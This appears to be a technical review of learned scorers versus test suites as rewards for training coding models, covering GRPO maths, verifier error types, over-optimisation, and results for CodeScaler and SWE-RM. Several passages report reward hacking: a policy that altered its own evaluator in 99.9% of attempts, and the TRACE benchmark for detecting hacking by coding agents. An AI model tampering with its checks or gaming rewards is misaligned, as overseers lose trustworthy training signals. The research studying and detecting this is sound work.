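| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7 | 66.2 | 52.2 | 63.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 57.9 |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 54.5 |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9 | 48.0 | 52.9 | 57.8 |

Output improved overall accuracy for thirteen of the fifteen judges. The two exceptions were the InternVL3 models, and InternVL3-78B lost more than ten points. Its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 42.9% on web design but rose on problem solving, the category for logic and algorithms. The most likely explanation is that these models handled screenshots badly, since web tasks are much more visual than algorithmic ones.

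Seeing a program's output raised the fifteen judges' accuracy on problem-solving tasks by an average of 6.5 points. These tasks are the most similar to the others in this comparison, but their labels are people's preferences, not test results. The voters had seen the programs run, so giving a judge the output brings its evidence closer to theirs. Output helps with a subtle bug only if the run triggers it. If it doesn't, a judge that relied on the output might not check the code further.

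### Combining scores and tests

Jain and colleagues also built a verifier that uses tests to choose among the 26 attempts at each task. It first keeps the patches that pass the most of the project's existing tests, then ranks them by how many new tests they pass. A separate 32-billion-parameter agent writes the new tests, ten per script. This verifier solved 43.7% of tasks, compared with 42.8% for the scorer. At least one of the 26 attempts was correct for 64.4% of tasks, so each method chose an incorrect patch on more than 20% of tasks when a correct one was available.

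The tests and the scorer had different weaknesses. For most tasks, fewer than 20% of the new tests distinguished the best correct patch from the best incorrect one, so patches often tied. For a few tasks, up to 10% of the tests favoured a wrong patch. The scorer rarely produces ties, but an agent's confident summary may mislead it.

The combined method keeps only the patches with the highest scores and adds each one's score to the number of new tests it passes. The scorer's output is between 0 and 1, so at this stage it can only break ties. Suppose the method keeps the top three of these four patches:

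| Patch | Score | New tests passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 7 | 7.9 |
| B | 0.7 | 8 | 8.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 8 | 8.6 |
| D | 0.2 | 9 | removed |

The scorer alone would choose A and the tests alone would choose D, but the combined method chooses B. If B is the correct patch, the scorer helped by removing D and by breaking the tie between B and C.

On SWE-bench Verified, the combination solved 51.0% of tasks, 7.3 points more than tests alone. Jain and colleagues also measured simpler versions:

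| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Scorer alone | 42.8% |
| Scorer and the project's existing tests | 47.4% |
| Scorer, existing tests and Agentless's new tests | 48.8% |
| Full method without removing low-scoring patches | 49.8% |
| Full method | 51.0% |

More than half of the improvement over the scorer came from the project's existing tests, which don't target the reported bug but catch patches that break something else. Raghavendra and colleagues likewise found that combining their checklist with generated tests could beat either alone.

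Extra tests can improve results more than extra coding attempts. Going from 16 to 21 coding attempts raised the combined method's result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while running the test-writing agent five more times instead raised it to 49.3%. Jain and colleagues note that test-writing runs are usually much cheaper than coding attempts.

Counting passed tests isn't the best use of them either. *ACES* (2026) treats each test as a vote and points out that a plain count gives a misleading test as much influence as an informative one. Suppose a model writes eight tests for the counting function. Six have no element equal to k, one has such an element and the right expected count, and one has such an element and the wrong count. The correct version passes seven tests and so does the `>` version. With a weight wⱼ for each test j, a program's score becomes

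s = Σ wⱼbⱼ

where bⱼ is 1 if the program passes test j and 0 if it fails. Any weighting that trusts the right boundary test more than the wrong one puts the correct program first. The difficulty is working out which test to trust without knowing which program is correct.

A complete test suite is a much stronger baseline than a few generated tests. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) compared scorers with full suites on four benchmarks and found that the scorers were 8.6 times faster. A staged method used quick checks to remove obvious failures before the scorer ranked the remaining programs. It was 11.64 times faster than running the full suite, but 8.26% less accurate.

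## How scoring errors change what a model learns

When a scorer is used to choose one program from several, an inflated score leads to a single bad choice. In reinforcement learning, the same error changes the policy's weights, so the policy writes more programs like the overrated one. The harm depends largely on whether the errors follow a pattern. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a scorer that consistently overrates nearly correct programs can train the policy to write them.

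### From a score to a weight update

GRPO, the algorithm that Venkatkrishna and colleagues used to train judges, is also a common way to train coding models. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe one round of it in four steps:

1. The policy writes G programs for the same task x.
2. The verifier gives each program yᵢ a reward rᵢ.
3. Each reward becomes an *advantage*, which measures how far it lies above or below the group's average: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
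4. The policy's weights change by η × (1/G) × Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x).

Here π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the policy gives to program yᵢ, ∇ is the direction in weight space that raises this probability fastest, and η is the step size. The update makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Take a group of four programs, with rewards either from a complete test suite or from a scorer that slightly overrates the near miss:

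| Program | Test reward | Advantage | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.73 | 5.0 | 0.91 |
| Near miss | 0 | −0.58 | 5.4 | 1.09 |
| Plainly wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 1.0 | −0.91 |
| Plainly wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0.6 | −1.09 |

The test rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, and the scores have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 2.21. The scorer's only mistake is to rate the near miss 0.4 above the correct program, but as a result, training reinforces the near miss most strongly. The policy would still improve at first, because it would write fewer plainly wrong programs.

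Incomplete tests do less damage in this example than the scorer in the table. If no test triggers the near miss's bug, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages are 1, 1, −1, −1. Training then reinforces the correct program and the near miss equally, whereas the scorer favours the near miss.

If every program in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing about that task from the rewards. This happens often with pass-or-fail rewards. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had a small model answer nearly 25,000 maths problems eight times each and checked the answers with four sets of rules. Under each set, all eight answers got the same reward in about two thirds of the groups.

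A scorer can still rank the programs in such a group. If all four are wrong, reinforcing the near miss may help the model move towards a correct program. A high score for a near miss is most harmful when a correct program in the same group scores lower.

### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier's error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. The error is *systematic* if its probability also depends on some other feature of the task or the answer, such as its format or how close it comes to being right.

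Suppose a verifier accepts 85% of correct programs and 20% of incorrect ones, with random errors and a reward of 1 for acceptance. Correct programs then earn 0.85 on average and incorrect ones 0.20. The gap is

J = true-accept rate − false-accept rate = 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65

A perfect verifier would have a gap, J, of 1. Rad and colleagues show that when errors are random, the sign of J determines whether the policy gets better or worse, and its size affects how fast. The average difference in advantage between correct and incorrect programs is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If a quarter of the policy's programs are correct, this difference falls from 2.31 with a perfect verifier to about 1.35 with this one, so the policy still improves, but more slowly.

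Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a three-billion-parameter model on Python tasks while corrupting its rewards at chosen rates. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

The theory also predicts that a policy trained with random errors will eventually reach the same accuracy as one trained without them. In the experiments, it didn't catch up within the training budget. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that accuracy reached 20.8% with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when most were wrong acceptances.

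Real errors are also less independent than the theory assumes. Xin found a correlation of 0.53 between the checker's errors on answers in the same group, so eight answers carried about as much independent information as 1.7. Shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation. The experiment covered only maths, but code should have a similar problem because the same tests check every program in a group and miss the same bug each time.

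A verifier's overall error rates can hide a systematic preference for near misses. Suppose a second verifier also accepts 85% of correct programs, but accepts 90% of near misses and only 2.5% of plainly wrong programs. If near misses make up a fifth of the wrong programs, it accepts 20% of wrong programs overall, so J is again 0.65. But the gap in acceptance rates between correct programs and near misses is 0.85 − 0.90 = −0.05. The policy therefore learns to avoid gross mistakes and, more slowly, to prefer near misses to correct programs.

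Egashira and colleagues studied a similar case with sums of long decimal numbers, which a computer can always check. With an accurate verifier, their models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%. They then made the verifier accept any answer within a certain distance of the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave. Because almost all answers earned the full reward, the model had little signal to learn from and its progress stalled.

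A verifier that accepted close answers on only one side of the correct value did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it accepted half the range of wrong answers. A verifier's initial error rate was therefore a poor predictor of the harm it did. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided errors steadily pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate.

Systematically rejecting correct answers was less harmful. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the models switched to another format and kept learning. Accepting close answers stalled learning, but the stall largely disappeared when an accurate verifier set the rewards on one step in ten. For code, this suggests using a scorer on most steps and a thorough test suite on some, although arithmetic is too simple to show how well that would work.

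### Near misses later in training

A policy's mistakes change as it learns. Any reasonable verifier penalises programs that crash or ignore the task, so those failures should become rarer, and near misses may make up a growing share of wrong programs. A verifier that stays the same can therefore get worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones. If near misses grew from 20% to 60% of wrong programs, the second verifier above would accept 55% of wrong programs instead of 20%, and J would fall from 0.65 to 0.30. If all wrong programs were near misses, J would be −0.05.

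This is an inference from indirect evidence, since none of these studies follows a code scorer through training and records how often it prefers near misses. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. They note that nobody has directly measured whether tests on fixed sets of answers understate the errors a policy can exploit during training. However, they cite one maths reward model that scored individual reasoning steps and lost accuracy as training went on.

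In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) had two large language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, judge programs that had passed the few original tests in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Some of these programs were correct, and others contained bugs that only a larger set of tests exposed. The two judges reached AUCs of 0.89 and 0.79 on programs by small models, but 0.62 and 0.64 on programs they had written themselves.

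Each judge did about as badly on the other's programs as on its own, so leniency towards its own programs doesn't explain the drop. As in CodeJudgeBench, the stronger models' mistakes were probably harder to spot. But the two sets also differed in other ways, and most of the wrong programs by the larger models had no correct program for the same task to compare with. The AUCs therefore partly measure whether a judge can recognise tasks with weak tests.

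Zhang also looked for a shift during training, using tests as the reward. Three models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights trained for 400 steps on MBPP's original tests, about three per task. The share of rewarded programs that failed a larger suite of about 105 tests per task didn't grow for any of them. It didn't grow in runs twice as long with two of the models either, although one of these comparisons could easily have missed a small rise. These results suggest that the problem doesn't always get worse, but they come from small models and easy tasks, with rewards from tests rather than a scorer.

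### Reward over-optimisation

As training raises the score, true quality may stop rising and then fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines *over-optimisation* as the stage at which the true reward falls as the learned reward rises. A program can score well because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. Early in training, the policy can raise its score by fixing obvious faults. Once those are gone, more of the gains may come from programs the scorer overrates.

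Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used its labels to train other reward models, optimised policies against those, and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they started. The constants α and β depend on the learned reward model's size and training data. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at d = 2.7 and falls back to its starting level at d = 7.4, even if the learned reward model's score is still rising.

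Developers often penalise a policy for moving too far from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty raised the learned score at a given distance but didn't measurably improve the gold score. Larger policies in these experiments over-optimised about as much as smaller ones.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which train directly on preference pairs. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers.

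These experiments used general preferences instead of code. For code, Gupta and Joshi report a related result: a policy trained on the verdicts of a four-billion-weight model levelled off at a best reward of 0.704. With a 30-billion-weight verifier, it reached 0.871. With code, developers can also run a separate test suite from time to time and stop training when its pass rate begins to fall. They can't do this for essays or for code that is too hard to test.

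### Accurate scores that barely differ

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which program scores higher, but training also depends on the size of the difference. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that a reward model with perfect accuracy can still train a policy very slowly. They measure the spread of rewards by their variance over the policy's own outputs, which is half the average squared difference between two of them:

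V = ½ × average of (r(y) − r(y′))²

The time needed for a given improvement provably grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the rewards earned by the model's outputs. If the variance falls to a thousandth of its value, the minimum time becomes ten times as long. Training slows because the objective is nearly flat when all likely outputs earn almost the same reward.

In an experiment with chat prompts, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained a policy with 2.8 billion weights on several substitutes. One substitute kept ArmoRM's ranking, so its accuracy was 100%, but squeezed the scores together, so their variance was only 0.111. Another ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly, but its scores had a variance of 0.630. The true reward rose much more slowly with the first substitute than with the second.

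After one pass through the data, improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. Accuracy still matters, especially in longer training, where less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner and could eventually make the policy worse. The best reward model also varied from one policy to another, because the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's outputs and nearly identical scores to another's.

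Best-of-N selection doesn't have this problem, because a tiny lead is enough to put the right program first. GRPO divides each score's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 become advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, exactly as they would if the gaps were ten times larger. This helps if the small gaps reflect real differences in correctness. If all four programs are correct, however, the gaps may reflect only comments or variable names, and GRPO then trains the policy towards a style as strongly as it would towards correctness. A test-based reward would give all four programs an advantage of zero. Gupta and Joshi describe a variant called Dr. GRPO that skips the division, so small gaps stay small.

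Comparing programs within a task also affects which scoring errors matter. Shum and colleagues analyze how AUC and calibration affect training, using a simpler algorithm that takes the raw score as the reward. In their analysis, ranking an incorrect trajectory above a correct one pushes the policy in the wrong direction, and the share of such pairs is 1 − AUC. Poor calibration adds a bias to the updates.

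They say that the argument extends to GRPO, but GRPO ignores errors that shift every score for a task equally, because it subtracts the group's mean score. Unlike AUC, it also never compares programs from different tasks. The best offline test of a scorer for GRPO would therefore compare programs that the current policy wrote for the same task, including near misses.

### Errors in test rewards

Replacing a scorer with tests doesn't remove systematic error. A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time the policy writes it, so the error doesn't average out over training. In Zhang's experiment, among groups with at least one program that passed the smaller suite, 12% to 14% had none that also passed the larger one. All the positive advantage in those groups went to programs that the larger suite rejected.

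Zhang audited 2,821 of these programs from one of the models and confirmed real bugs in 48%. Many of the others failed because of faults in the larger suite, such as invalid inputs or tests that rejected correct code. The confirmed bugs looked like honest mistakes, and the models had mostly made the same kinds of mistake before training. The weak tests seem to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the models to look for gaps in the tests.

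Policies can also learn to exploit a test reward, especially if they can interfere with the software that checks them. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a policy that could alter its own evaluator eventually did so in 99.9% of its attempts, and its real accuracy fell to 1.2%. A policy can't interfere in this way with a scorer that only reads the finished program, though it can still learn what kind of text the scorer overrates.

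### Detecting reward hacking

A developer could have a judge read the policy's work and flag reward hacking before it earns a reward. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a benchmark for testing how well judges do this. It has 517 trajectories of coding agents, 268 with reward hacking and 249 without. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the trajectories, and three software engineers reviewed them.

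The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45% when it read one trajectory at a time and 63% when it compared several. The detection rate here is a macro F1 score, which combines missed hacks and false alarms for each class and averages the two results, so it is not the share of hacks caught. Random guessing would score about 50% on a set this evenly split, so 45% is poor. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single trajectories but missed a large share of the hacks.

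Judges were worse at recognising hacks when doing so required understanding what the user wanted than when the hack was visible in the code's structure. They also tended to accept a hack if the user in the trajectory had approved the result or the agent had disclosed what it did. The judges date from January 2026 or earlier, so newer models may do better, and real training runs may differ from the synthetic trajectories used here.

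Comparing trajectories suits GRPO, which already produces several attempts at each task. But judges were better at identifying the type of hack when 90% of the trajectories in a group were honest than when only 25% were. If a policy starts to hack in most of its attempts, the judge will have fewer honest ones for comparison, so hacking may be easiest to detect before it becomes common.

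## Training results with learned rewards and with test rewards

A reward model trained on reliable test results can now train a coding model about as well as the tests themselves, and sometimes slightly better. A general-purpose reward model does much worse, even if it spots small bugs equally often. In a direct comparison on software repair, using tests and a reward model together gave the best result.

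The experiments below train copies of the same model with different rewards and count how many benchmark tasks each copy solves. A task counts as solved if the code passes the benchmark's tests, so a copy can still get credit for code with a subtle bug that the tests miss. A higher score therefore shows that a copy solves more tasks, but it may still make as many subtle mistakes.

### Early experiments

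*DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024), a report from the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek, contains one of the first comparisons. DeepSeek trained a scorer on compiler feedback, and using it as the reward worked clearly better than using the raw feedback on two in-house sets of LeetCode problems. DeepSeek then used the scorer in all its later experiments. Its explanation is that the scorer was more robust and generalised better. This is plausible, because a scorer that learns from many problems can average out mistakes in the feedback on any one of them. But the test sets were private, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

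Zeng and colleagues got less favourable results with their scorer, AceCodeRM-7B. They trained three models on the hardest quarter of their questions, once with the scorer's reward and once with a pass-or-fail test reward. The table gives the average of nine benchmark scores, in percent:

| Starting model | Before training | AceCodeRM-7B reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
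| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |

The scorer was slightly ahead of the test reward on the first model, slightly behind on the third, and clearly behind on the second. The second model had not previously been trained to follow instructions, and both rewards raised its HumanEval score by more than 20 points. On harder benchmarks, training with the scorer lowered its results from 28.7% to 25.7% on LiveCodeBench and from 45.8% to 41.9% on one version of BigCodeBench. Training with the test reward left the LiveCodeBench result almost unchanged and raised the BigCodeBench result to 48.6%.

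Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking. A scorer that simply misjudges programs for harder tasks could produce the same pattern, so the scores alone don't establish the cause. The test reward also wasn't a strong baseline, because a language model wrote the tests and the scorer's training labels came from those same tests.

AceCodeRM-7B was more useful for selecting programs than for training. Using it to choose among 16 programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct raised the average score from 55.2% to 57.6%, while using it to train the same model raised the average by only 0.1 points.

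Zeng and colleagues compare their pass-or-fail reward with the one used for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. DeepSeek had preferred a learned reward model for its 2024 coding model, but for R1 it used rewards that a program could check.

### CodeScaler and pass-or-fail tests

The strongest evidence that a scorer can replace tests during training comes from CodeScaler. Zhu and colleagues trained two general language models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, on the 24,000 contest problems in the DeepCoder dataset, whose verified tests should favour the test reward. Every run used GRPO with eight attempts per problem, and most lasted 250 steps.

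The table gives the average share of correct programs on LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and CodeForces, in percent:

| Reward | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| Pass-or-fail tests | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 38.6 | 43.3 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 29.3 | 35.1 |

CodeScaler beat the test reward by 1.6 points with the smaller policy and 4.2 points with the larger one. The smaller policy's biggest gain was on CodeForces, where it scored 19.6% with CodeScaler and 16.4% with tests, a difference of about 15 of the 467 problems. The two rewards were level on MBPP.

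On a fifth benchmark, LiveBench, CodeScaler led the test reward by 2.8 points with the 8B policy but trailed it by 6.2 points with the 14B policy. Each figure appears to come from a single training run, so a gap of one or two points could be luck. CodeScaler's lead with the 14B policy on the other four benchmarks is less likely to be luck.

### Keeping broken code from earning reward

Zhu and colleagues require each response to pass the syntax check mentioned in the first section and to contain a single block of code. A response that fails either requirement gets a reward of zero.

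Zero isn't necessarily a low score, because a Bradley–Terry scorer can give a valid program a negative number. If a valid but poor program scored −5, a response with no usable code would earn more. Zhu and colleagues prevent this by converting each valid program's score z into

f(z) = ln(1 + e^z)

The result is always positive, so valid code always gets a higher reward than invalid code. A score of −5 becomes 0.007, and a score of 5 becomes 5.007. Differences between high scores stay almost the same. Differences between very low scores nearly disappear, which matters little if those programs are all plainly wrong.

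Early in training, 30% to 37% of responses were invalid. By step 250, the share had fallen to about 7% for the 8B policy and 1.3% for the 14B policy. Responses that split the code into several fragments had almost disappeared by step 150.

The Skywork run in the table above didn't have these safeguards, so its comparison with CodeScaler isn't entirely fair. Adding them raised the 8B policy's average from 29.3% to 32.0%, which accounts for 2.7 points of CodeScaler's 9.2-point lead. The remaining 6.6 points come from the scorer. AceCodeRM's run probably lacked the safeguards too, in which case its 33.2% is lower than it would have been with them.

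### Problems from the scorer's own training set

CodeScaler scores programs without running them, but it was trained on test results from the same 24,000 problems. Its training pairs came from an earlier run in which Qwen3-8B-Base was trained using those tests. When CodeScaler scored the 8B policy's programs, its training data therefore already included that model's attempts at the same problems.

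This gives CodeScaler an advantage it wouldn't have on new problems. If it had seen many correct and incorrect attempts at the counting task, it could have learned what a correct solution looks like, and then recognised the `>` version as wrong without working out what "at least" requires. A high score on training problems can therefore reflect memory as well as an ability to find bugs.

The comparison also leaves out the work of building CodeScaler, which required good tests and a full reinforcement learning run that used them. A developer who already has tests for every problem would save little by training a scorer for those problems. The benefit is greater if the scorer works on other problems whose tests are weak or missing.

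Zhu and colleagues tested this on KodCode and rStarCoder, the synthetic datasets from earlier sections. CodeScaler hadn't learned from test results on these datasets, so these experiments are more independent. Test rewards were also a weaker baseline here, because language models had produced the tests or the expected outputs.

CodeScaler again beat the pass-or-fail reward on the four-benchmark average. On KodCode, it led by 1.7 points with both the 8B and 14B policies. On rStarCoder, it led by 0.6 points with the 8B policy and 2.2 with the 14B policy.

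CodeScaler's usefulness on new problems therefore doesn't depend entirely on memory. But good tests on good problems still gave better results. The 8B policy reached 37.0% when trained with verified tests on DeepCoder, compared with 35.3% with CodeScaler on KodCode and 36.1% with CodeScaler on rStarCoder.

### Paying for partly correct programs

Zhu and colleagues attribute CodeScaler's lead over tests to its finer scores, which can still rank attempts that all fail.

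Tests can also give finer rewards if the developer uses the pass rate. A program that passes 14 of 16 tests then earns 0.875 instead of 0. Zhu and colleagues tried this too, which makes it possible to separate the benefit of finer rewards from the benefit of a learned scorer. The four-benchmark averages, in percent, were:

| Training problems | Policy | Pass or fail | Pass rate | CodeScaler-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
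| DeepCoder | 8B | 37.0 | 36.9 | 38.6 |
| DeepCoder | 14B | 39.1 | 42.8 | 43.3 |
| KodCode | 8B | 33.5 | 33.7 | 35.3 |
| KodCode | 14B | 37.7 | 37.2 | 39.4 |
| rStarCoder | 8B | 35.4 | 36.3 | 36.1 |
| rStarCoder | 14B | 38.4 | 41.2 | 40.6 |

CodeScaler's lead over the pass-rate reward is smaller and less consistent. With the 14B policy on DeepCoder, replacing the pass-or-fail reward with the pass rate gained 3.7 points, and replacing the pass rate with CodeScaler gained only 0.5 more. On rStarCoder, the pass rate did slightly better with both policies. CodeScaler was still clearly ahead on KodCode, and on DeepCoder with the 8B policy.

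Including LiveBench doesn't change this much. With the 14B policy on DeepCoder, the five-benchmark averages are 42.00 for CodeScaler and 41.97 for the pass-rate reward. Zhu and colleagues' results include several exceptions to their claim that CodeScaler consistently beats the pass-rate reward on all benchmarks.

A pass-rate reward can reinforce subtle bugs. If two of sixteen tests include an element equal to k, the `>` version of the counting function earns 0.875 and the correct version earns 1. Training favors the correct version when both appear in a group, but if the policy writes only `>` versions and worse programs, training reinforces the `>` version. The good results suggest that the extra signal helped more than this reinforcement hurt, at least as measured by the share of benchmark tasks solved.

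### Training on problems without tests

A scorer can also provide rewards for problems that have no tests. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 20,000 new problems by combining topics from existing ones. They had already trained the 8B policy on DeepCoder with CodeScaler's scores, and they trained it for another 250 steps on the new problems, again with CodeScaler's scores.

The average score across the four benchmarks rose by a little more than one point. Scores rose from 19.6% to 22.2% on CodeForces, from 75.9% to 77.5% on MBPP, and from 24.8% to 25.8% on LiveCodeBench, but hardly changed on CodeContests. The LiveBench score rose more, from 29.9% to 34.7%.

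The policy might have improved by a similar amount with 250 more steps on its original problems. When Zhu and colleagues extended a separate training run on DeepCoder from 250 to 650 steps, the share of correct programs kept rising, which supports that possibility. The experiment with new problems therefore shows that training can continue without tests, but not that the new problems were better than more training on the original ones.

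The longer run also provides some evidence against over-optimisation, in which a policy's score rises while its programs get worse. The average score and the share of correct programs rose together throughout. Over the first 200 steps, the average score rose from 1.73 to 8.82, and the share of programs with negative scores fell from 32.2% to 2.1%.

This result covers one policy on problems that were well represented in the scorer's training, so over-optimisation may appear sooner with other policies or problems. Zhu and colleagues also kept a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, which they found helped stabilise training with a scorer. CodeScaler's tendency to overrate some long wrong programs evidently didn't stop the policy from improving, though it may have slowed it.

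A smaller reward model can train policies about as well as a larger one. CodeScaler-4B did almost as well as the 8B version, and the 1.7B version did about as well as AceCodeRM-7B, which has four times as many weights.

### Equal accuracy on bugs but different training results

In Paul and colleagues' benchmark, Skywork-V2-8B chooses the correct program over the buggy one in 87.3% of pairs, and CodeScaler-8B does so in 87.4%. Despite this similar accuracy, CodeScaler raised the 8B policy's average by 13.6 points when used as a training reward, while Skywork raised it by 7.0 with the same safeguards.

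AceCodeRM-7B's accuracy also doesn't match its training results. It gets only 82.5% of the pairs right, but the 8B policy trained with it did slightly better than the one trained with Skywork, even when only Skywork had the safeguards. A developer choosing a training reward by accuracy on these pairs would have had no reason to choose CodeScaler over Skywork, and would have ranked AceCodeRM last.

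The most likely reason is that the benchmark and the training run involve different comparisons. The benchmark consists mostly of human mistakes and their repairs, and many of these pairs share nearly all their text. GRPO compares eight separate attempts by one model, and these attempts may use different algorithms and have different faults. CodeScaler learned from this kind of attempt, and for the 8B policy, the attempts came from the same starting model and problems.

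Other results are consistent with this explanation. When choosing among eight programs for LiveCodeBench problems, CodeScaler picked a correct one 3.6 percentage points more often than Skywork. It also led Skywork by at least 15 points on model-written contest programs with misleading text. Tests on separate attempts by a model therefore gave a better indication of the training results than tests on one-bug pairs.

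CodeScaler also trained on programs written for the wrong problem. Skywork may be more likely than CodeScaler to reward good-looking code that doesn't solve the given problem, which would matter more during training than on a benchmark where both programs attempt the same task. Zhu and colleagues don't report training results without the mismatched programs, so those programs' contribution to the gap is unknown.

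Bug detection still matters, because a scorer that can't find bugs wouldn't train the policy to avoid them. But accuracy on bugs from one source doesn't establish that a scorer can rank the attempts a particular policy will make.

### Combining tests with SWE-RM

Shum and colleagues compared three rewards for training coding agents, which were tests, their scorer SWE-RM, and a combination of the two. They started with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which they had first trained on examples of agents at work. The policy made 16 attempts at each problem, with up to 100 rounds of commands and responses per attempt. The training algorithm, GSPO, compares rewards within each group of attempts, as GRPO does.

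With s as SWE-RM's score from 0 to 1, the combined reward is:

| Result of the attempt | Reward | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 1 + s | 1 to 2 |
| Finishes but fails the tests | s | 0 to 1 |
| Doesn't finish | −0.5 + s | −0.5 to 0.5 |

The ranges mean that a failed attempt can never earn more than one that passes. The scorer's main effect is to rank attempts that have the same test result. Suppose a group has four finished attempts:

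| Attempt | Tests | s | Combined reward | Advantage with tests alone | Advantage with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| B | pass | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| C | fail | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.00 | −0.34 |
| D | fail | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.00 | −1.40 |

If B contains a bug that the tests miss, the scorer reduces B's reinforcement. If C is a correct repair that an overly strict test rejects, the scorer reduces C's penalty. Both mistakes remain, because B still has a positive advantage and C a negative one. When every attempt fails, the combined reward can still favour the most promising ones.

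On SWE-bench Verified, the policy trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of tasks, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The tests-only run improved slowly at first and levelled off early. The run with SWE-RM alone improved quickly at first but did less well later. Shum and colleagues attribute this to errors in SWE-RM's scores. Their explanation is consistent with the concern that a scorer becomes less reliable as a policy's remaining mistakes become subtler, but they didn't measure SWE-RM's accuracy during training.

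The 3.0-point gain is only 15 tasks out of 500, with one attempt per task. Two equally good policies could differ by that much by chance. Results on four other benchmarks make luck a less likely explanation, because the combined reward came first on all of them. The percentages of tasks solved were:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
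|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated scorer | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

Training with SWE-RM alone worked about as well as training with tests on the first three benchmarks and slightly better on Terminal-Bench. As with CodeScaler, some of this success may depend on familiar problems, because the training problems came from SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, which had also supplied examples for SWE-RM. SWE-RM also reads the output of commands the agent ran, so it isn't judging repairs from the code alone.

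### When a bad scorer supplies the reward

The policy trained with the poorly calibrated scorer in the table scored 8 to 15 points lower than the one trained with tests. Shum and colleagues chose this scorer because it was about as good as SWE-RM at selection but had worse AUC and calibration. They trained it on 5,000 trajectories and SWE-RM on about 100,000.

This isn't the scorer that made training collapse in the experiment from the first section. That was scorer B in the table below, and scorer A was the one that trained the policy steadily. Shum and colleagues trained both on 20,000 trajectories, but with different contents:

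| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes to failures | 2 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Agents that produced the examples | several models | a different model from the policy's family |
| Source of the problems | several collections | SWE-rebench only |

B was trained mostly on failures, from a narrower range of agents and problems, so the attempts it scored during reinforcement learning may have been less like its training data. This difference could explain the collapse just as well as poor calibration does, and it could also have caused the poor calibration.

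"Poorly calibrated" may also be the wrong name for the fault. Like GRPO, GSPO cancels errors that shift every score for a problem equally, so only errors in the order or spacing of the attempts' scores remain. To show how much calibration matters by itself, Shum and colleagues would have to change it while keeping the ranking fixed.

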